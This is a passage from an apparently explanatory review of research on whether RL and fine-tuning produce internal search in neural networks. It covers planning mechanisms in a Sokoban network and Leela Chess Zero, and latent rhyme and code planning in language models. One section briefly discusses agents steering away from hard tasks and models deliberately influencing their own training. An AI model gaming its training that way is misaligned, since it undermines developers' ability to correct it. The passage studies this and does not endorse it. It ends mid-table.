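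Most of the proofs assume that the model chooses its next step using only the target and its current position. Under this assumption, the best solution for supervised fine-tuning is to copy frequencies. If N counts how often each combination appears in the training routes, then

P(next point | target, current point) = N(target, current point, next point) / N(target, current point)

The training data doesn't determine the output for a combination that never appears in it. For example, if the data includes routes from A to B and from B to C, but no route to C that passes through A, nothing in supervised training teaches the model to get from A to C by way of B.

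Policy gradient has the same loss as supervised training on the valid routes the model has just generated, if the reward is 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one and there is no KL penalty. Its advantage comes from new data, because as the model improves, it finds valid routes missing from the original examples and trains on those too.

The probability of an invalid route falls to zero on the training pairs, but so does variety. In the experiments, the model ended up with a single route for each pair, and further training made it worse on new pairs. A KL penalty preserves variety at some cost in accuracy. With the penalty, a step's final probability is proportional to

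(its probability in the base model) × exp(its chance of leading to a valid route / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a step that always leads to a valid route gains at most a factor of about 7.4 over one that never does, so a good step that was very rare in the base model may stay rare.

For Q-learning, the timing of the reward is crucial. With one reward for a complete valid route, every stable solution gives all next points except the target the same score, which removes the information about the map. The alternative is to reward the model for reaching the target and penalize it whenever it uses a link that doesn't exist. As long as training keeps trying every combination, the score of a possible next point then approaches

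(1 if there is a link to it) + (1 if the target is reachable from it) − 1

Points score highest when they are linked to the current point and can reach the target. This version kept its variety, could learn from another model's routes, and did much better than policy gradient on new pairs.

None of these models needs to search. The successful Q-learning model uses a heuristic based on good information: it has learned from which points it can reach the target, and it steps to any neighbour that is one of them. A one-layer network has little capacity for anything else, so the analysis can't show what a deep network would learn. But it shows that RL can beat supervised training at planning without producing a model that searches.

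### What a pretrained start changes

The claim about fine-tuning concerns RL on a model that already has many skills. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* examines what those skills contribute. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an RL task in terms of states, actions and rewards. The extended version, called a "thought MDP", adds thought states inside the agent and thought actions, which change only those states and earn no reward.

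Since later rewards count for less than earlier ones, thinking has a cost, and the paper proves that an optimal agent would never think. A standard improvement step in RL will nevertheless choose a thought action under one condition:

value(world state, new thought state) > value(world state, old thought state)

The value of a thought state is the reward the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. Thinking therefore increases expected reward only if the agent already behaves better in some other thought state than in its current one.

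The paper's example is an agent that has two thought states and moves along a corridor of ten squares. It walks away from the goal in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks there directly, without thinking first.

The experiment in a five-by-five gridworld, in which only pretrained agents learned anything, shows the same mechanism. During pretraining, the agent imitated a player who wrote "A" before going to the lower right corner and "B" before going to the upper left. RL then rewarded the agent for visiting the lower right corner followed by the upper left. The agent that could still write letters learned to write "A", walk to the lower right corner, write "B" and walk to the upper left.

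Without letters, a pretrained agent learned more slowly because it had to find another way to trigger its old routines. Two or three moves down in a row usually kept it heading for the lower right. In both cases, RL only taught the agent when to start each routine, and according to the paper, thought actions involve no look-ahead search.

It also reports that language models meet the condition for thinking to be useful. Eleven models added up five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out in the prompt. With the partial sums, accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b. Because the prompt supplied the partial sums, the result shows that the right intermediate text helps, but not that the models would write it themselves.

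What a pretrained model can learn through reinforcement learning (RL) also depends on which outputs it happens to produce during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The barrier comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than RL in general, since RL could teach behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing when the reward gave partial credit for getting close.

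This applies most directly to written search. RL can reinforce writing out several options and comparing them if the base model sometimes does so, but an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to reinforce if the model never does. A search in the activations, however, has no separate probability of being tried. The model can reach a right answer by luck or by heuristic, and the update can then adjust any weights whose change makes that answer more likely. So the proofs that absent strategies stay absent don't rule out a new internal procedure developing gradually.

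### A preference for features that are easy to detect

An older experiment gives some reason to think that training will favor the easier option. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and negative text otherwise. In one version, the intended feature was a rating above six out of ten, but the same prompts also had an irrelevant feature, the word "review" in front of the rating. The model could earn full reward in training by relying on either feature.

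The researchers measured how easily a small classifier could learn to detect each feature from the pretrained model. The easier the intended feature was to detect relative to the irrelevant one, the more the fine-tuned model relied on it. They then added prompts that had the irrelevant feature but not the intended one, which penalized models that relied on the irrelevant feature. The number of counterexamples the model needed depended on the task. For one pair of features, 1% of the training data was enough, but the version with ratings needed 5%, and one where the model had to count spaces needed 50%.

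If the same holds for whole procedures, a training run will favour search only if the easy heuristics fail on enough of its data, possibly a large share. This is a considerable extrapolation, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the experiment tested one pair of features at a time, and the researchers excluded runs that failed to reach a good policy.

Later work on larger models is consistent with RL relying on features the pretrained model already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models' internal features before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning replaced many of them, while RL added few and mostly kept the originals. A network could still build a search from old features, but the same result would be expected if RL mainly changes which situations trigger existing heuristics.

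### When a model shapes its own training data

Udell argues that selection pressure is strong because a model can steer away from tasks it would fail, and that this ability favours coherent optimizers. The strength of this argument depends on who chooses the tasks.

In most RL on mathematics problems, the model answers a prompt and receives a reward, and the trainer then gives it the next prompt from a fixed set, whatever it answered. Clay and colleagues note that this corresponds to a contextual bandit, a simplified RL problem in which an action affects the immediate reward but not the situations that follow. The model influences which answers it trains on, but it can't avoid a hard problem by answering badly.

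Training can still drift towards easy problems. *POPE* (2026) attributes this to ray interference, a bias towards problems where the model can already earn reward. According to *Ray Interference* (2019), the effect arises when different objectives pull on the same weights and the model's data changes as its behaviour improves. This resembles the avoidance Udell describes, but it can happen without the model steering towards easy problems. *POPE* counters it by guiding the model with human-written solutions to the hard problems.

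In an intermediate case, the training software picks problems according to how well the model is doing. DAPO, for example, discards a group of attempts at the same problem if they all succeed or all fail. The model's performance then affects its training data, but only through a rule that the developers wrote.

Udell's argument applies better when the agent's own actions determine which tasks it gets next. Suppose an agent can choose between easy and hard jobs, each with a reward of 1 for completion, and it completes 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its average reward is 0.55 if it chooses each type equally often and 0.9 if it always chooses easy jobs. RL will reinforce choosing easy jobs, and the agent will then get little practice on hard ones, so it may never improve at them.

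But the agent doesn't need internal search to behave like this. A rule such as "skip jobs that mention databases" could produce most of the gain. A bad rule can even survive because it keeps the agent out of situations where training would correct it, even if nothing in the agent represents that outcome. Long tasks reward consistency, because an agent with a 1% chance of undoing its work at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without doing so. Reliable heuristics can provide that consistency too.

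Standard RL reinforces behaviour for the reward it earns within an episode, and doesn't directly reinforce it for its effect on later updates. Researchers study whether models could influence their own training, but a model would already need goals and some understanding of how training works to do so deliberately. Deliberate influence on training therefore can't explain how search first arose.

Training may still favour search when actions affect later steps of a task. A coding agent can't choose its next assignment, but its edits determine which errors it sees, and an early mistake can make the rest of the task harder. An agent that predicts the results of an edit before making it could therefore earn more reward.

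## What confirmed internal search looks like

A training run can reward search without producing it, so judging a run requires a standard for what counts as a positive finding. Two closely studied game-playing networks provide one. One solves box-pushing puzzles, and researchers now partly understand its search at the level of individual weights. The other plays chess and looks ahead, but the evidence that it compares options is weaker, and it sometimes finds the winning move internally and then plays a different one.

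### A network that stalls for time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard research version has four boxes on an eight-by-eight board, with 900,000 training levels and separate test levels, so memorizing solutions doesn't help much.

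In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free RL to train networks from scratch on Sokoban, with no built-in simulator of the game and no hand-written search. The most successful design has three recurrent layers and runs through the full set three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in a row. It also carries its activations over to the next move. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board.

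Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Their network solved 99% of the test levels, and its performance fell only slightly on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. A rule that maps the board straight to a move would give the same answer after any number of extra steps, so the gain suggested that the network was using those steps for further computation. It could still have been running heuristics that need several steps to pass information across the board.

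In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and found a similar effect. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without this extra time, it failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those levels it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

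The network had also learned to get thinking time for itself. It sometimes paces, walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though every step costs it 0.1 points of reward. Several observations suggest that most of this pacing is useful:

- Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, before the network has committed to anything.
- The network paces when its plan is poor. At the start of a loop, the plan that a probe read from its activations scored 51% for agreement with its later moves, against 68% at comparable moments without pacing. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than it did elsewhere.
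- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that cost less than moving, it used that action for much of its stalling. The total time it spent stalling stayed roughly the same.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network has an internal plan. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush and colleagues trained their own network of this design and set three conditions for calling it a planner. The network has to form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans have to influence its actions.

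Probes trained to look for plans predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still, the routes became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation.

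The researchers then changed the agent's plan by editing its activations. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. The edits marked the short route as one the agent would never use and pointed the agent towards the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In a harder version, where the edits had to send a box along the long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

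Bush and colleagues also tracked the network through its first 50 million training steps. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once probes could read its plans well. They report signs of planning in a second game and in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, so recurrence may not be essential.

These results establish latent planning, which meets the first and third conditions. The evidence for evaluation was weaker, consisting mainly of individual levels in which the plan first followed an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one. A network could revise its plans this way without comparing two of them.

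The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network was not searching. Its definition of search required the network to select the plan with the highest predicted value. The study found plans that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. The thinking time a level needed also did not depend on how many positions the A* search algorithm would have to explore. The evidence at that point was consistent with search, but also with a network that keeps improving a single plan by heuristic.

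### How the search works

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) settled much of this by studying the mechanism. It examined all 96 channels of the Sokoban network and found that the network's plans can be read without probes. In 59 of the channels, which the paper calls path channels, the activations directly represent future moves. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later go right. If the network plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares the box will leave and a "right" channel on the next two.

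Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves further ahead. This lets a plan include two boxes using the same square at different times. The later push is stored in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The network builds and uses its plan as follows:

1. It marks the starting points. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on or next to their squares.
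2. It extends the paths. A kernel is a small block of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. "Plan-extension kernels" lengthen paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner.
3. It stops at obstacles. Walls and other boundaries contribute negative values, which prevent a path from continuing through them.
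4. It prunes dead ends. The same kernels carry negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle. This erases the last few squares and gives an alternative a chance to grow.
5. It chooses between rival paths. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.
6. It acts. Other channels pick out the next move from the finished plan and pass it to the output.

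All these stages run simultaneously and repeatedly, on many squares at once. Each pass of a kernel extends a path by only one square, which also explains why extra thinking time helps.

In one test level, the network pruned a path that led to a dead end. The path grew backwards from a target and, at a junction, went straight on instead of turning, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path and weakened the choice to go straight, so the turn at the junction replaced it and led to the box. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall.

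They repeated this test on similar cases from 512 levels. Changing the sign prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions. They tested the competition between paths on a level with two equally good routes. One route disappeared within two steps when the suppressing connections were present, but both stayed active without them.

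Other experiments measured how much the network relies on these plans by erasing what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference could come from erasing more channels, but erasing a random set of 37 path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

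They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that represent box movements and 53.2% for those that represent the agent's own path. Edits based on the 2024 probes worked less often (82.5% and 20.7%), partly because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels that hold the next move worked about 99% of the time, but that is weak evidence of planning, since any network has to represent its next move somewhere before making it.

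A good account of a mechanism should also predict something new. On boards much larger than those in training, the researchers saw path activations fade before the two ends could meet. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, having previously failed on those larger than 15 by 15. For this test, a small probe replaced the output layers, which only fit the original board size. Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition.

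### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

The Sokoban network extends candidate plans, evaluates them and acts on the result, so it does search internally, although its evaluation is crude. It strengthens or weakens plans as it extends them and keeps the strongest, without ever computing a score for each complete plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which must also represent an objective. They propose that this objective is the strength of the path activations. Targets raise it and obstacles lower it, these changes spread along each path, and the network chooses between paths based on their strength. This works somewhat like a value function, which in RL estimates expected future reward.

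It also differs from the reward used in training. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a longer path should be worth less, but the activations don't take length into account. The network usually picks short paths only because they tend to connect first. To test this, the researchers gave it two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven. It chose the longer path when each had two squares left to fill, and the shorter one when the longer path had three left and the shorter had two.

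The network lacks a clearly separate objective. The same activations represent both what the network plans to do and how good the plan is, and the earlier attempt to find a value for each plan failed. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but describe what they found as only "sort of a value function". The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the way paths start and spread, which might count as "explicitly represented" on a loose reading but hardly on a strict one.

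The mechanism is also only partly understood. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it follows. The evidence for search is still strong, but whether the network counts as a "mesa-optimizer" depends on how strictly one defines "objective".

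### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The research on it is mostly about its policy network, which uses a single forward pass to assign a probability to every legal move. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It represents each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model represents tokens.

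The policy network learns to reproduce the results of the engine's tree search. When the engine plays against itself, the search visits some moves more than others, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. The version in these studies learned by supervised training on searches guided by an earlier network. It therefore has to predict in one pass what a long search would recommend. This rewards internalized search about as directly as training can, but good enough heuristics could also predict the results.

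Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead in about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has a single winning first move. The opponent's reply counts as the second move, and the player's follow-up as the third. They found three kinds of evidence:

- The square where the third move lands is unusually important for choosing the first. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. For the third move's landing square, this could lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to about 13%, on average, in one of the middle layers. The effect was more than three times as large as the biggest effect among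 the squares not directly involved.
- One part of the network carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. This part is an attention head, a component that copies information between positions. Blocking a single connection in it, one number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the right move's probability substantially in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights, and seem to work out what a piece could do after the third move.
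- A probe could predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence that Leela considers a future move before making the current one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per position and didn't test whether Leela compares lines. Their finding therefore counts as latent planning under the definitions used for language models.

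In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer lines and to positions with two good options. Probes found some information about the fifth move and much less about the seventh. The same attention head was often involved at each distance, which suggests a procedure that Leela can reuse. But the head's role depended heavily on the type of position, and it mattered most when checkmate was close.

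To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two promising lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the first move of one line made Leela favour the other. Disrupting a line's third move often did the same, as expected if Leela weighs the later consequences of both options. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one solution. Cruz also says the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Two learned patterns could each support a different first move, and damaging either pattern would then favour the other move.

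### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the network follows it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) investigated this in the same version of Leela. After each layer, the researchers passed the activations directly to the part of the network that normally produces the final answer, to see which move it would choose at that point.

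In many puzzles, Leela ranked the winning move first in some middle layer but played a different move. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The same difficulty criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so forgetting is not rare. They kept only forgotten puzzles in which Leela, once given the first move, assigns a probability above 50% to each of its later winning moves.

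Look-ahead contributes to the discarded solutions. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether it instead fails in these positions and a middle layer finds the move by luck, by repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the same connection carried information from it back to the first move's landing square. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. In forgotten puzzles that showed look-ahead and where the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer, blocking that one connection removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time. Other routes or heuristics must therefore support many of the discarded solutions as well.

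In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final block of the network remains to override it. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve giving up material, and almost half lead to a forced checkmate. In about two thirds of the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Leela also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of cases it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela plays.

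Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a bias toward safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. To test this, they calculated which change in the activations would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats and applied it near the end of the network. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

That figure is strong evidence for the override, but it probably includes some puzzles that the change solved in another way. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so a push towards aggressive moves should help even where look-ahead found nothing. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. With the change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles overall but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes to the activations had much less effect, so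 the direction of the change matters.

The training objective doesn't explain Leela's wrong moves either. The researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training would therefore have penalized Leela's choices if such positions had come up. They were probably too rare for training to correct a preference that works well in ordinary games.

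A network can therefore run a search and still give a wrong answer, so finding a search doesn't show that it controls the answer. The study doesn't establish exactly how the last layers implement the preference for safety, and its causal tests cover only one network.

### Five signs to look for

Together, the two cases suggest five signs of internal search. None of the first three is enough by itself, because other kinds of computation can produce each of them.

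| Sign | How to test for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute helps | Give the trained network more steps before it has to act | Heuristics that need several steps to pass information along |
| A probe can read out a plan | Predict later actions from the activations, and compare with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network | Information that the network holds but doesn't use |
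| Changing the plan changes behaviour | Write in a different plan and see whether the network carries it out, compared with random edits of the same size | Latent planning with only one candidate |
| The mechanism is located | Find the parts that extend, evaluate and choose between candidates, and show that disabling each one causes the expected failure | Very little, if the account covers all three steps |
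| The search decides the output | Compare the result of the search with the final answer, especially where simple heuristics would give a different one | Heuristics that happen to agree with the search |

The Sokoban network shows all five signs to a good degree. Leela clearly shows the second and partly shows the third. Damaging its representation of future moves changes its choice, but these experiments didn't give it a new plan to carry out. Researchers have located some of the mechanism for looking ahead but not one for comparing lines. The first sign is hard to test in Leela because its forward pass has a fixed length. The forgotten puzzles show that the fifth often fails.

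The fourth sign is the most convincing and by far the hardest to obtain. The Sokoban network has about a hundredth as many weights as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its memory is also laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan and could recognize one. Language models have no such layout, so failing to find search in one is weaker evidence that it isn't there.

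### Neither network was a fine-tuned base model

These networks show that training can produce planning inside a network, and in the Sokoban case a search, but not that fine-tuning can. Neither began as a base model with heuristics from pretraining. (Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned Leela slightly, but only so that it could work without earlier positions in the game.) The Sokoban network learned one game by RL from the start, and the competition between its paths had formed after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. Leela learned from the results of a search that engineers had written.

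The difference matters because pretraining could leave less for search to add, or it could supply parts of a search procedure. The results from the two game-playing networks don't show which effect is larger.

Judging from Leela, fine-tuning could also make a model act more like a planner without teaching it any new search. If the base model already looks ahead but its later layers often override the result, fine-tuning could weaken the override. The model would then plan better in practice, but comparing its performance before and after fine-tuning would not show whether it had learned new search.

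## Measuring latent planning before and after instruction tuning

Most evidence on planning inside language models concerns latent planning, which falls short of search. A few studies have tested for latent planning in both base and fine-tuned models, mainly instruction-tuned ones, and found it in the base models too.

### How researchers test for a plan

The standard example of latent planning, retold in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, which suggests that it was not choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

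When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which wouldn't happen if Claude picked the rhyme at the last moment. When the researchers inserted a word that doesn't rhyme, such as "green", Claude ended the line with it.

A feature in these studies is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept. Researchers find features by training a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the rhyme experiment into a procedure for any text:

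1. Let the model write its output, and pick a later token as the possible target.
2. Look for features that are active at an earlier position and point to the target. Applying the model's output layer directly to a feature gives a list of the tokens it makes more likely, and the target has to be near the top.
3. Subtract the feature from the activations at the early position, and let the model write on from there.
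4. Count the feature as a plan if the next token changes, at least one other token before the target changes, and the target disappears. If suppression works only just before the target, the model was improvising.

Hanna and Ameisen call the effect on the target forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning. They give an example of forward planning without backward planning. When a model completes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the early representation probably doesn't shape the text in between.

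Hanna and Ameisen also show that a probe can be misleading. They repeated an earlier experiment in which models had to continue a story by introducing a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal didn't change.

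### Two candidates without a comparison

Claude's couplet comes closer to search than the "accountant" example, because two possible endings were active at once. But this doesn't show that Claude evaluated them. The carrot in the first line might have activated "rabbit" more strongly than "habit", and Claude might have used whichever was more active. Suppressing "rabbit" would then leave "habit" as the stronger candidate, which is consistent with what the researchers saw. To show search, they would also have to find that a candidate weakens when it would lead to a worse line, much as a path in the Sokoban network weakens when it runs into a wall.

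In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives more systematically. They trained small transformers from scratch to write a route between two points on a map. Each map had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no points between the start and the goal. They compressed the model's activations from before it answered into short codes and measured how much information these codes shared with each route.

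On short routes that the model solved, its activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't take as with the decoy. On longer routes the ratio was only 1.45. The model may have been considering both correct routes, but it could also have marked every point that connects to the goal without comparing any routes. The measure is statistical, and the experiment didn't change the activations to test whether this information affects the model's choice.

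The same study measured how far ahead the models' activations carry information about later decisions. On text from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens mostly determine the next one, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In route-finding it stayed high, and on short routes the activations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Working backwards from the goal would produce this pattern. These models were trained only to predict tokens, so information about distant decisions or about alternatives is not a sign that fine-tuning has changed anything.

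### Where a model keeps its plan

A model could also write a good couplet by looking back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* tested for this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The researchers copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into one position in the original couplet. If the model uses a plan stored at the line break, copying activations there should change the rhyme.

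This worked only in Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts when the researchers changed the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models, although probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line. Copying activations at that word changed the rhyme in most models, but this is weaker evidence of a plan because it may only change the word that the model has to rhyme with.

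In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Changing only what those heads moved produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing everything at the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so they are imprecise, but the contrast with the other models is large.

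### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All their main experiments used post-trained models, so the trend reflects size, not tuning. In the simplest task, the models chose between "a" and "an" before words such as "accountant". Most of the answers needed "a", and every model did well on these. When the answer needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time.

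The smaller models often produced the right answer but did not choose the preceding words to fit it. In another task, some dogs leave and the model must give the number remaining. Small models gave the correct number but wrote "there are 1 dog" because they had chosen the verb without using the number.

Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely where they had got it wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely directly. When they held all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, such as ones for writing "a" or "an".

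Longer plans were much rarer. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of a couplet's first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between often changed too, but this didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. With the features still changed, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after its original words as after the altered ones. The researchers found a few signs of planning for short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

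A smaller experiment compared the base and post-trained versions of these models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were better at choosing "an", but only the post-trained models learned to use "is" reliably on the dogs task. Hanna and Ameisen think the training data explains this, because sentences about accountants resemble pretraining text, while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the post-trained models had a new mechanism for the dogs task or made better use of an old one.

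### Rhymes in base and tuned models

Maar and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all of them. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to its activations on a new line. This intervention, known as steering, changes the rhyme without identifying individual features.

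Steering a model from "wing" towards words like "light", for example, changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. All the models, including the base models, produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did prepare for the rhyme.

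Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on these measures than their base versions, but they also rhymed better, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Given the prompt "A rhyming couplet", a base model may continue with text that doesn't rhyme, in which case it has no rhyme to plan. Tuning could therefore raise the average planning score just by making the model attempt the task more consistently. Developers also chose their own mix of training methods for the tuned versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method.

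Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and it worked on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. Instruction tuning therefore probably didn't create the transfer of rhyme information that *Where's the Plan?* found in Gemma3 27B.

### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* makes the closest comparison of a base model with its tuned version. It applies the suppression test to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot, the tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test for a plan at any point in the line. Two groups of features supported "habit", one for sounds and one for compulsion (as in "had to grab"), but they affected the choice only at the last word, so the model had apparently improvised.

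Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because the Gemma study tested one couplet and required a feature that points to a particular word, while Maar and colleagues averaged over many couplets and counted any word with the right sound. A model that represented the sound but not yet a specific word could fail the Gemma study's stricter test.

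Most of the Gemma study concerns code. The researchers took 60 basic Python exercises that the tuned model solves and searched for plans in its answers. Testing every feature at every position would take millions of trials per exercise, so they kept only the features that help explain the model's next token, grouped those pointing to the same later token, and suppressed each group together.

In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the code needs the number 1 to pick out that item. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote the number, when it was about to write a comma and begin the sorting instruction. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, so it never wrote the "1" and failed the exercise.

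The procedure could classify only 24 of the 60 exercises. The tuned model planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11. The others were ambiguous, for example because the target already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The researchers then gave the same 24 exercises to the base model:

| How the tuned model solved the exercise | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
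|---|---|---|
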